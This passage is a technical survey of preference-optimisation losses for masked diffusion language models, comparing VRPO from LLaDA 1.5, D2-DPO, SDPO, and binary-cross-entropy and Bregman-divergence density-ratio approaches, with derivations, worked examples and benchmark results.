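The network in a masked diffusion model outputs probabilities for the missing tokens, so a text version of DPO can use log-probabilities instead of squared errors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, built such a version for LLaDA, the eight-billion-parameter model described above. Most of their work concerns the randomness of the estimated ratio and how it harms training.

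### The evidence lower bound of a masked model

Take an answer $x$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $c$. Choose a number $m$ between 1 and $L$ at random, mask $m$ of the tokens to get a damaged copy $\tilde x$, and add up the log-probabilities that the network gives to the correct missing tokens. Scaled by $L/m$ and averaged over all such copies, this sum is the ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{m,\tilde x}\left[\frac{L}{m}\sum_{i\,\text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x^i\mid\tilde x,c)\right]\le\log p_\theta(x\mid c)$$

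LLaDA's original training loss masks each token with probability $t$ and divides by $t$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues instead mask a fixed number of tokens, because this gives less variable estimates with the same average.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, "New York" and "Los Angeles". The reference model gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and the trained model gives "New York" 80 per cent. The true log ratio for "New York" is $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$. When both words are masked, each model predicts them separately, and the difference between the models' total log probabilities is $2\log 1.6=0.94$. When only one word is masked, both models can infer it with certainty from the other, so the difference is 0. Each case has a weight of one half, so the average is 0.47, which equals the true log ratio.

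The ELBO is exact here because the order in which the model reveals the words doesn't affect the probability of the answer. In general, the ELBO is the average log-probability of the answer over all the orders in which the model could reveal the tokens one by one. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average probability, which is at least as large. If an imperfect network gave a two-token answer a probability of 4 per cent in one order and 1 per cent in the other, the log-likelihood would be −3.69 and the ELBO −3.91.

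Zhu, Wang and colleagues consider this gap negligible in a well-trained model. That is plausible at the start of preference training, but nothing in the loss keeps an answer's probabilities under different token orders in agreement afterwards. For a rejected answer, the ELBO can fall further than the likelihood. The likelihood is also that of a sampler that reveals tokens in random order, whereas LLaDA often reveals the tokens predicted with the most confidence first.

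### Bias from a noisy score

Putting ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods in the DPO loss gives $-\log\sigma(s)$, where

$$s=\beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_w)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_w)\big]-\beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_l)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_l)\big]$$

is the preference score. A long answer has far too many masked copies to average over, so training uses an estimate $\hat s$ from a few random ones. This estimate is correct on average, but the loss computed from it is too high, for the same reason as in Diffusion-DPO: $-\log\sigma$ is convex. If the true score is 0 and the estimates are $+6.6$ and $-6.6$ in equal numbers, the average loss is 3.3 instead of 0.69. A larger batch of pairs makes the average loss less variable but leaves this bias unchanged.

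The noise also distorts the gradient. DPO gives a pair the weight $\sigma(-s)$, which is 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a score of 2. If the estimated score is equally likely to be 6.6 too high or 6.6 too low, the weight is almost 0 half the time and 0.99 the other half, or about 0.5 on average. The pair then has about four times the influence it should, and the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found important is largely lost.

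Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of $\hat s$, averaged over pairs, limits the bias in the loss. The variance that the estimate adds to each pair's loss is at most four times the variance of $\hat s$. Reducing the variance of $\hat s$ therefore lowers the limits on both the bias and the added variance.

### Variance-reduced preference optimisation

Variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) does this in three ways. The simplest is to use more masked copies of each answer. The variance of an ELBO estimate is inversely proportional to the number of copies, $n$, but the computation grows with $n$. The default is $n = 8$.

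VRPO also spreads the copies over as many noise levels as possible. With $n_t$ time steps and $n_m$ masked copies at each, the variance of an ELBO estimate is

$$\frac{V_t}{n_t}+\frac{V_m}{n_t\,n_m}$$

where $V_t$ comes from the choice of time step and $V_m$ from the choice of tokens to mask. For a fixed total $n=n_t n_m$, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest with one copy at each of $n$ steps.

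The trained and reference models receive the same masked copies of each answer, just as both networks in Diffusion-DPO receive the same noisy image. In the "New York" example, a shared mask gives a log ratio of 0.94 or 0, with a variance of 0.22. With separate masks, the log ratio can also be 1.39 or −0.45, the latter with the wrong sign, and the variance rises to 0.53. Sharing masks reduces the variance whenever the two models' estimates are positively correlated, as they normally are when one model is a copy of the other. Zhu, Wang and colleagues call this antithetic sampling. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies ELBO estimates to unpaired labels, calls it common random numbers.

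Sharing masks reduces noise in the gradient less than in the density ratio estimate. The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so shared masks reduce noise only in the weight on each pair. The direction of the update still depends on which tokens happen to be masked.

### What VRPO did for LLaDA

Zhu, Wang and colleagues made LLaDA 1.5 by training LLaDA 8B Instruct for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, with $\beta=0.2$. About 35 per cent of the data was creative writing, 18 per cent knowledge questions and 14 per cent mathematics. They used reward models to select good samples and replaced some preferred answers with the output of stronger language models. Training took about 405 H100 GPU hours, less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used for pretraining.

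The table gives their results for different sampling choices. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable requirements. Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult requests.

| Time steps × masked copies | Same masks for both models | Variance of score | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
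| Before preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 × 1 (LLaDA 1.5) | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |

LLaDA 1.5 improved on all nine of the main benchmarks. Some gains were small, such as 42.2 to 42.6 on MATH, and differences of this size mean little because the researchers chose the best sampling settings for each model and task. The score fell from 37.0 to 35.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning outside the main nine.

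On GSM8K, using one masked copy per answer gains 1.5 points, and using eight gains 4.7. But eight copies require about eight times the computation, so a fairer test of VRPO holds the budget fixed. With four copies, spreading them over four time steps beat using a single step on every benchmark, though the margins were modest. The three-point margin on HumanEval amounts to five of its 164 problems.

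The result without shared masks is harder to explain. The variance of the score rose about a thousandfold, yet GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points and Arena-Hard reached its highest value. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation is that training depends on the gradient rather than the value of the loss, and the gradient's variance, measured in one layer of the network, rose only from 2.5 to 10.6.

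The measured variances are also rough. Theory predicts a fourfold reduction from one copy to four, but the table shows a twentyfold reduction. The figures come from 128 pairs with eight repetitions each, so a few extreme pairs could dominate them. More seriously, neither set of experiments includes a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone. Stronger models wrote some of those answers, so imitation could account for part of the improvement over LLaDA.

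### D2-DPO and jump rates

Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) derive the loss differently in *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*. Their method, Discrete Diffusion DPO (D2-DPO), treats generation as a continuous-time Markov chain, which stays in one state until it jumps to another at a random moment. Each possible jump has a rate $R_t(x_t,j)$, so that over a short interval $\Delta t$ the process moves from $x_t$ to $j$ with probability $R_t(x_t,j)\,\Delta t$.

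The derivation cuts time into short intervals and then follows that of Diffusion-DPO. Letting the intervals shrink to zero turns the contribution of each moment into

$$D(x_t)=\sum_{j\ne x_t}\left[R^q_t(x_t,j\mid x)\log\frac{R^\theta_t(x_t,j)}{R^{\text{ref}}_t(x_t,j)}+R^{\text{ref}}_t(x_t,j)-R^\theta_t(x_t,j)\right]$$

Here $R^q_t$ is the rate of the jumps that lead back to the known clean sample $x$. The logarithm compares the two models' rates for those jumps. The remaining terms account for the time between jumps, because a model that jumps more often is less likely to stay in its current state.

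With masking, the only jumps are from a mask to a token. The network's probabilities for each masked position add up to one, so both models have the same total jump rate and the waiting terms cancel. With time running as in LLaDA, this leaves

$$D(x_t)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\text{masked}}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^i\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^i\mid x_t,c)}$$

and the loss for a pair is the average of $-\log\sigma\big(\beta D(x^w_t)-\beta D(x^l_t)\big)$ over random times and masks. This is essentially the LLaDA 1.5 loss with one masked copy per answer and shared masks. The remaining differences are small: D2-DPO uses the same masking level for both answers, and masks each token independently instead of fixing the number. Its last step is again Jensen's inequality, and the resulting gap is the bias that VRPO tries to reduce.

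Borso, Paglieri and colleagues tested the loss only on a toy problem. Their model generated strings of bits, and a valid string represented an integer as that many ones followed by zeros. Each preference pair favoured an odd integer over an even one. After training, more than 90 per cent of the generated strings represented odd integers. The share of valid strings fell early in training, then rose above its starting level. The experiment shows that the loss can shift a distribution without destroying its structure. It is weak evidence of how the loss would perform on language, where preferences are inconsistent and the set of good answers is very large.

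Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran both methods on harder tasks, as baselines for their own method, in *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition*. In protein design, D2-DPO raised the share of sequences predicted to be stable and to fold correctly from 34.4 to 61.0 per cent, and VRPO raised it to 56.6 per cent. In DNA design, VRPO's sequences had higher predicted gene activity than D2-DPO's, 4.60 against 2.97, but only 15.8 per cent of them passed a related test of whether the cell could access the DNA, against 35.6 per cent for D2-DPO. VRPO's lower variance therefore gave it no consistent advantage. On LLaDA 8B, D2-DPO raised the IFEval score from 52.9 to 53.8 but lowered the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 78.1.

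### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The largest application is in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which converts autoregressive models into two diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. The models generate text in blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and apply masked diffusion within each block. Each block is conditioned on the clean text of the earlier blocks, so the probability of an answer is the product of the blocks' conditional probabilities, and the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood can arise only within blocks.

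Their DPO stage follows supervised fine-tuning and uses 1.5 million preference pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The reference is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. They estimate each ELBO from a single random draw of the time step and masks, whereas LLaDA 1.5 used eight. More pairs can compensate for noisy gradients, but not for the bias from applying the sigmoid to a noisy estimate. The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.18 across its benchmarks, close to the 73.60 of the autoregressive Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Those scores reflect the whole training process, not DPO alone.

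*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar estimate in large-scale reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that score better than average. To measure how far an answer's probability has moved, the method sums the log-probability differences between the current model and the slightly older version that wrote the answer, over all blocks and several noise levels. Both versions receive the same masked inputs. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also gives both models the same masks, and divides the difference by the length of the answer. LLaDA 1.5 doesn't divide by length, so its scores and their noise tend to grow with answer length.

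More sampling cannot solve some of the problems that arise in reinforcement learning. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes unstable training to the high variance of ELBO estimates. According to *GDSD* (2026), as few as four masked copies can be enough, but the bias from using the ELBO as a likelihood can still make training collapse. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) notes that evaluating the ELBO at fixed time points reduces the variance but not the bias. This bias comes from the gap between the bound and the likelihood. VRPO reduces a different bias, which comes from the sigmoid and shrinks as the number of copies grows.

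These findings may overstate the danger for DPO. Reinforcement learning typically exponentiates the estimated log ratio, so an error of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. In DPO, an error of 1 in the score changes a pair's loss by less than 1.

Bie and colleagues describe one proposed remedy, Sandwich Policy Gradient, which raises the lower bound on the likelihood of answers with high rewards and reduces an upper bound for those with low rewards. Reducing an upper bound forces the likelihood down if the bound falls far enough. But *DiPOD* (2026) shows that such a bound for masked models has a single logarithm outside an average over entire denoising paths. The bound doesn't split into separate terms for each noise level, and an estimate from one sample is generally biased.

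### A whole sequence or one noise level

For a preference pair, stepwise decomposition preference optimisation (SDPO) leads to the same formula as D2-DPO, but Han and colleagues, who proposed SDPO, interpret it differently. In LLaDA 1.5, each masked copy gives a noisy measurement of the log ratio of the whole answer, so several measurements should be averaged inside the sigmoid. SDPO treats each noise level as a separate problem, in which the model should become more likely to restore the preferred answer from that particular masked copy. One pass through each network gives the ratio for that copy exactly, without using a bound, and the average over noise levels belongs outside the sigmoid.

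The log ratio of the denoising probabilities can differ widely from the log ratio of the answer itself. When both words of "New York" are masked, the denoising log ratio is 0.94, which is correct for guessing the words independently but twice the log ratio of the answer.

Han and colleagues prove that solving the problem at every level also solves it for whole paths, but only for a special reward that adds up over the steps. The network also cannot generally reach the optimum at each level. If both words are missing and the reward favours "New York", the optimum makes the two words more likely together. A network that predicts them separately can only make each word more likely on its own, which also raises the probability of combinations such as "New Angeles".

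In the protein experiment, the choice of interpretation made little difference. With two sequences per comparison, SDPO reached a predicted stability score of 0.529, against 0.500 for D2-DPO and 0.548 for VRPO. With 25 sequences and their numerical scores, SDPO reached 1.119. Much of its advantage on this task therefore seems to come from using more sequences and their scores in each comparison.

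## Binary cross-entropy over preferred and rejected samples

DPO and its diffusion versions score the two samples of a pair together. Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, scores each sample separately, with label 1 for a preferred sample and 0 for a rejected one. *Target Concrete Score Matching* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues at Apple, 2025) uses BCE to fine-tune a masked diffusion language model on preferences. Its loss needs the same density ratios as DPO but has a different optimal model, regardless of the amount of data.

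### How a classifier estimates a density ratio

Mix equal numbers of samples from two distributions, $p$ and $q$, and train a classifier to tell which distribution each sample came from. Where $p$ is three times as dense as $q$, three out of four samples come from $p$, so the best answer is a probability of 75 per cent, or odds of three to one. In general, the best classifier $D^*$ satisfies

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},\qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

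so its odds are the density ratio. If the classifier computes a number $f(x)$ and outputs $\sigma(f(x))$, training moves $f$ towards $\log(p/q)$ by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\log\sigma(f(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log(1-\sigma(f(x)))\big]$$

Estimating a density ratio with a classifier requires samples from both distributions but not the value of either density. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) credits the link between classification and density ratios to Qin (1998).

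A generator can be trained in this way by taking $q$ as the reference model and $p$ as the distribution to imitate, and defining $f$ as $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ instead of using a separate network. The best $f$ is $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$, so the best $p_\theta$ is $p$. The classifier is then part of the generator, as the reward model is in DPO. Zhang and colleagues considered a separate ratio network, but alternating between training it and the generator resembles the training of generative adversarial networks and tends to be unstable. Direct Discriminative Optimization, a method for image generators, also builds its classifier from a density ratio in this way.

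### Least squares, cross-entropy and generalised KL

Classification is one of several ways to estimate a density ratio, and Bregman divergences provide a common form for them. Take a strictly convex function $F$ and draw its tangent at $v$. The Bregman divergence is the height of $F$ above that tangent at another point $u$:

$$D_F(u,v)=F(u)-F(v)-F'(v)(u-v)$$

It is zero only when $u=v$. Now let $u$ be the true ratio $r^*=p/p_{\text{ref}}$ and $v$ the model's ratio $r$, and average the divergence over samples from the reference model. The true ratio is unknown, but it multiplies only $F'(r)$, and averaging $r^*F'(r)$ over the reference is the same as averaging $F'(r)$ over $p$. Up to a constant, the loss is therefore

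$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[F'(r)\,r-F(r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[F'(r)\big]$$

which needs only samples and the model's own ratio. Zhang and colleagues use three choices of $F$. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) describes the same family. The last two columns below give the size of the gradient with respect to $\log r$, which is how hard one sample pushes on the model.

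| Estimator | $F(r)$ | Loss | Push from a sample of $p$ | Push from a reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) | $(r-1)^2/2$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^2/2]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]$ | $r$ | $r^2$ |
| BCE | $r\log r-(r+1)\log(r+1)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log(1+r)]+\mathbb{E}_p[\log(1+1/r)]$ | $1/(1+r)$ | $r/(1+r)$ |
| Generalised KL | $r\log r-r$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log r]$ | $1$ | $r$ |

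LSIF, generalised KL and BCE all have the same optimum, $r=r^*$, but they push on samples with very different strength before reaching it. For a reference sample with $r=100$, the push is 10,000 under LSIF, 100 under generalised KL and 0.99 under BCE. The ratio of a long answer is a product over many tokens and can easily become that large, so it is a practical advantage that BCE's push on a reference sample never exceeds 1. If $p_\theta$ is a proper distribution and the reference samples come from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the average of $r=p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ over them is always 1, so generalised KL reduces to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the samples of $p$.

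Zhang and colleagues print the BCE loss with the wrong sign in the main text and in their first algorithm, and minimising that version would drive the ratio in the wrong direction. The formulas in their appendix and in their preference algorithm are correct.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three estimators on a task without preferences: correcting the mismatched combinations that come from predicting masked tokens independently. They trained a ratio network on real text and on the reference model's own completions, then multiplied the reference model's probabilities by the estimated ratio. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 21.87 with BCE, 22.10 with LSIF and 21.74 with generalised KL, against 23.83 for MDLM, a standard masked diffusion model. EDLM, an earlier method that also uses BCE, reached 21.52. The two BCE results differ by 0.35, about as much as the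 best and worst of the three estimators, so the experiment shows that a ratio correction helps but not which estimator is best.

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three estimators on preference data, using two autoregressive models, of seven and eight billion parameters, and four benchmarks. BCE scored highest in four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, generalised KL in three and LSIF in one. On GSM8K, the larger model scored 46.3 before preference training, between 49.0 and 51.0 with the three estimators, and 38.7 after DPO. The choice of estimator therefore mattered much less on that test than the choice between these losses and DPO.

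### Apple's loss for preference pairs

Target Concrete Score Matching (TCSM) is a general framework for training discrete diffusion models. The "concrete score" of a text is a list of ratios, each the probability of a slightly altered text divided by that of the original. The model learns to match these ratios on clean data. Preference training is one of several applications of TCSM.

1. Draw a noise level $t$ and a prompt $c$ with its preferred answer $x_w$ and rejected answer $x_l$.
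2. Mask some tokens of each answer to obtain $x^w_t$ and $x^l_t$.
3. Run the trained model and the frozen reference model on both masked answers, and read off the probabilities of restoring the original tokens.
4. Form the two scaled ratios
$$r_w=\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid x^w_t,c)}{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid x^w_t,c)},\qquad r_l=\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid x^l_t,c)}{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid x^l_t,c)}$$
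5. Update the trained model to reduce
$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{r_w}{1+r_w}-\log\frac{1}{1+r_l}$$

Here $\beta$ divides the density ratio, whereas in DPO it multiplies the ratio's logarithm. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the log-probability of restoring the preferred answer is −6.0 under the trained model and −6.5 under the reference. Then $r_w=e^{0.5}=1.65$, and the first term is 0.47. If the values for the rejected answer are −7.2 and −7.0, then $r_l=e^{-0.2}=0.82$, and the second term is 0.60. The loss is 1.07, compared with $2\log2=1.39$ at the start of training.

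Zhang and colleagues define the ratio in their text for one token at a time, given all the others, but their algorithm writes it for a whole answer, so it is unclear which they intend. The first reading gives each token its own sigmoid. The second multiplies the token ratios and applies a single sigmoid to the product, so the sigmoid saturates much sooner for long answers.

With $\beta=1$, this is also the BCE version of the loss that Xiao and colleagues proposed for autoregressive models, whose whole-answer probabilities are exact. The theory calls for samples from the reference model as the second class, but both methods use rejected answers instead. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this substitution, which appears without comment in the TCSM algorithm. They note that the preferred and rejected answers together could also replace the reference samples, but they chose the rejected ones because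 they wanted to make those less likely, and found that this worked well.

### A fixed threshold instead of a comparison

Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the log density ratios $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ of the two samples. Since $r/(1+r)=\sigma(\log r)$, the two losses for a pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-\log\beta)-\log\sigma(\log\beta-s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)\big)$$

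DPO compares the log ratios of the two samples with each other, whereas BCE compares each log ratio with a fixed threshold, $\log\beta$. BCE pushes the preferred sample's log ratio above the threshold and the rejected sample's below it. The following two pairs have the same difference in log ratio, and both losses use $\beta=1$.

| $s_w$ | $s_l$ | DPO loss | BCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
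| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 1.36 |

In the second pair, the preferred sample has become less likely than under the reference model. The DPO loss does not change, but the BCE loss more than doubles. How strongly BCE protects against this drop in likelihood depends on the threshold. With $\beta=0.14$ the threshold is about −2, and the BCE loss for the second pair falls to 0.63.

The two losses are still closely related. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that BCE is an upper bound on the DPO loss. With $a=s_w-\log\beta$ and $b=\log\beta-s_l$, the BCE loss is the logarithm of

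$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}$$

The threshold cancels in $a+b=s_w-s_l$, so the first two terms alone give the DPO loss (with a DPO beta of 1), and the other two are positive. Their sum, $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$, is smallest when the threshold lies midway between the two scores. Jung and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold during training to keep it halfway between the average scores of the preferred and rejected samples. TCSM makes no such adjustment.

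In their tests of two language models on two preference datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge, BCE with a threshold fixed at zero did worse than DPO. The moving threshold clearly improved BCE in all four cases, and in two of them it beat DPO. These models were autoregressive, but the argument doesn't depend on how the model generates text, so a fixed $\beta$ may well hurt a diffusion model's performance too.

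### The role of beta and the optimum of the loss

Zhang and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a balance between preference and fidelity to the original model, but they do not analyse its effect. The results in the next few paragraphs follow from the loss by elementary calculus and do not come from their paper.

Dividing the ratio by $\beta$ shifts the classifier's logit by $-\log\beta$. Both log ratios are zero at the start of training, so the gradient weights the preferred sample by $\beta/(1+\beta)$ and the rejected one by $1/(1+\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, 91 per cent of the initial weight is on making rejected samples less likely, while with $\beta=5$, 83 per cent is on making preferred samples more likely.

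The optimum of the loss depends on two distributions: $p_w$, from which the preferred samples come, and $p_l$, from which the rejected ones come. For a given output $x$, the expected loss is

$$p_w(x)\log\!\big(1+1/r(x)\big)+p_l(x)\log\!\big(1+r(x)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $r=p_w/p_l$. If the ratios could take any values, the optimum would be

$$p_\theta(x)=\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{p_w(x)}{p_l(x)}$$

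But Zhang and colleagues state the target as $p_w$ itself. With $\beta=1$, the two agree only if $p_l=p_{\text{ref}}$, that is, if rejected samples follow the reference model's distribution. They generally don't, because they lost a comparison. Using rejected samples in place of reference samples therefore exaggerates the contrast with preferred samples.

A case with two possible outputs, A and B, shows by how much. The reference model gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and A's reward is higher by $\log 3\approx1.1$, so under the Bradley–Terry model A beats B three times out of four. Draw two outputs independently from the reference model and keep the preferred one. A quarter of the time both are A, and half of the time they differ and A wins with probability 0.75. The preferred sample is therefore A with probability $0.25+0.5\times0.75=0.625$, which is the stated target. (The formula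 that Zhang and colleagues print for $p_w$ adds up to one half and needs a factor of 2.)

The rejected sample is A with probability 0.375. With $\beta=1$, the unrestricted optimum is $0.5\times0.625/0.375=0.83$ for A and $0.5\times0.375/0.625=0.30$ for B. These add up to 1.13, so no model can have these probabilities. When the probabilities must add up to one, the loss is lowest with A at about 0.718. DPO, with its own $\beta$ set to 1, has its optimum with A at 0.75, because the reward multiplies the odds of A by three.

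This is the normalising constant $Z(c)$ again, which BCE cannot cancel. Xiao and colleagues omit it because $p_{\text{ref}}\times p_w/p_{\text{ref}}$ is already a proper distribution, so $Z(c)=1$. Their argument is sound for reference samples, but with rejected samples the sum is 1.13 in this example and varies by prompt.

For a normalised model, $\beta$ also changes the optimum, and in a surprising direction:

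| $\beta$ in TCSM | Initial weight on preferred sample | Initial weight on rejected sample | Probability of A at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

As $\beta$ grows, the rejected samples lose their influence and the loss turns into SFT on the preferred samples. The optimum of SFT is $p_w$, the method's stated target, so the method comes closest to that target when the rejected samples have almost no influence.

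The BCE optimum also depends on how the pairs were collected. If the dataset leaves out pairs of identical outputs, as most do, the preferred sample is A 75 per cent of the time, and the BCE optimum with $\beta=1$ rises from 0.72 to 0.85. The DPO optimum stays at 0.75, because it depends only on how often A beats B.

These figures hold for an answer of one token. In longer answers, the trade-off between minimising the loss and keeping the probabilities normalised differs from one masked copy to the next. The unrestricted optimum has the same ratio, $\beta^{-1}p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}=p_w/p_l$, at every noise level, but if "New" is unmasked and the model already gives "York" a probability of 1, that probability cannot rise.

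### Putting the reference distribution back

If both samples of a pair come independently from the reference model, then half of all its samples win and half lose, so $p_{\text{ref}}=\tfrac12p_w+\tfrac12p_l$. This suggests a simple repair, which is to use preferred and rejected samples together as the second class. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, do this for autoregressive models, with a share $\alpha$ of preferred samples in the mixture. With $r=p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, their loss amounts to

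$$\mathbb{E}_{p_w}\big[\log(1+1/r)+\alpha\log(1+r)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_l}\big[\log(1+r)\big]$$

Each preferred sample appears twice, once with label 1 and once with label 0 and weight $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the TCSM loss with $\beta=1$, which amounts to assuming that the reference model produces only rejected samples. In the example, setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ moves the optimum to 0.625, the stated target.

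Once a preferred sample is $1/\alpha$ times as likely as under the reference model, the gradient of its loss changes sign and pushes its probability back down. The earlier *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) makes the same assumption about the mixture but estimates $p_l/p_w$, which grows without limit wherever preferred samples are rare. According to Takahashi and colleagues, that method's gradients explode unless a further function limits the loss, and that function removes the guarantee of reaching $p_w$.

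The mixture assumption often fails in practice. In the data for LLaDA 1.5, stronger models wrote some of the preferred answers, so those answers were not samples from the reference model. Even when a single model wrote both answers, its share of good answers varies with the difficulty of the prompt, while $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt.

Higuchi and Suzuki value $p_w$ as a target because it exists whatever the structure of people's preferences, whereas DPO can converge to the wrong model if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. But when both samples come from the reference model, $p_w$ is only the distribution of the better of the two, so no output can become more than twice as likely as before. Lowering beta lets DPO move further from the reference model. A developer who wants a large change in behaviour may therefore prefer DPO, even if its model of human choice is too simple.

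### The sentiment experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their preference loss on one task, writing positive film reviews. They started from a diffusion model trained on web text and fine-tuned it for ten passes over preference pairs based on the IMDB review dataset, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. They took the reward from SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier, and measured diversity by the entropy of the generated texts. Higher values of $\beta$ gave higher average rewards and lower entropy.

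This is the reverse of DPO, where a higher $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference, and of the two-output example, where raising $\beta$ weakened the preference for A. The initial weights may explain this. With $\beta=5$, most of the gradient goes into imitating the preferred reviews, and a web-text model that imitates positive film reviews will become more positive and less varied. With $\beta=0.1$, most of it goes into suppressing the rejected reviews. With only two outputs, A must gain whatever probability B loses, but a language model can move that probability to other texts, many of which are not positive reviews.

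If this explanation is right, much of the gain could have come from SFT. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparison with SFT or DPO that could test this. The experiment shows that the loss can steer a masked diffusion model, and that $\beta$ controls the trade-off between reward and diversity on this task. It provides little evidence about instructions with many competing requirements, or about human judgements, because a single automatic classifier measured success.

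### Bregman divergences within a pair

BCE gives up the comparison within a pair, but ratio estimation doesn't require this. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, apply Bregman divergences to the comparison itself. Their method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), matches two ratios for each pair. One is the odds that people prefer $x_l$ to $x_w$, and the other is the model's version of those odds:

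$$R_\theta=\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right]^{\beta}$$

This $\beta$ is the one from DPO, and $Z(c)$ cancels as usual. The true odds are unknown, but the same pair can occur in either order, and swapping the two samples turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. With $h$ as the convex function, the loss therefore needs only the observed choices:

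$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

The function that yields BCE for separate samples gives, up to scale, $\log(1+R_\theta)$ here, which is the DPO loss. Generalised KL gives $R_\theta+\log R_\theta$, and least squares gives $R_\theta^2-2/R_\theta$. Kim, Bae and colleagues prove that every valid $h$ has the same optimum as DPO if the model is flexible enough. The choice of $h$ affects only how much each pair counts during training.

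They propose a family, parameterised by $\lambda$, that ranges from generalised KL at $\lambda=0$ to least squares at $\lambda=1$. It is scaled so that gradients at the start of training are the same size as in DPO. The table shows how a pair's weight depends on its score, $u=\beta(s_w-s_l)$.

| Loss | $u=-2$ (wrong order) | $u=0$ (start) | $u=2$ (right order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
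| $\lambda=0$ | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 13.68 | 0.50 | 1.85 |

With $\lambda=1$, a pair that the model already ranks correctly counts for more than it did at the start, unlike in DPO. The theorem assumes access to the full distribution of preferences, in which the weaker output sometimes wins. But a real dataset often contains each pair only once, with one label, so the losses with $\lambda\geq0$ can fall without limit as the model grows more certain.

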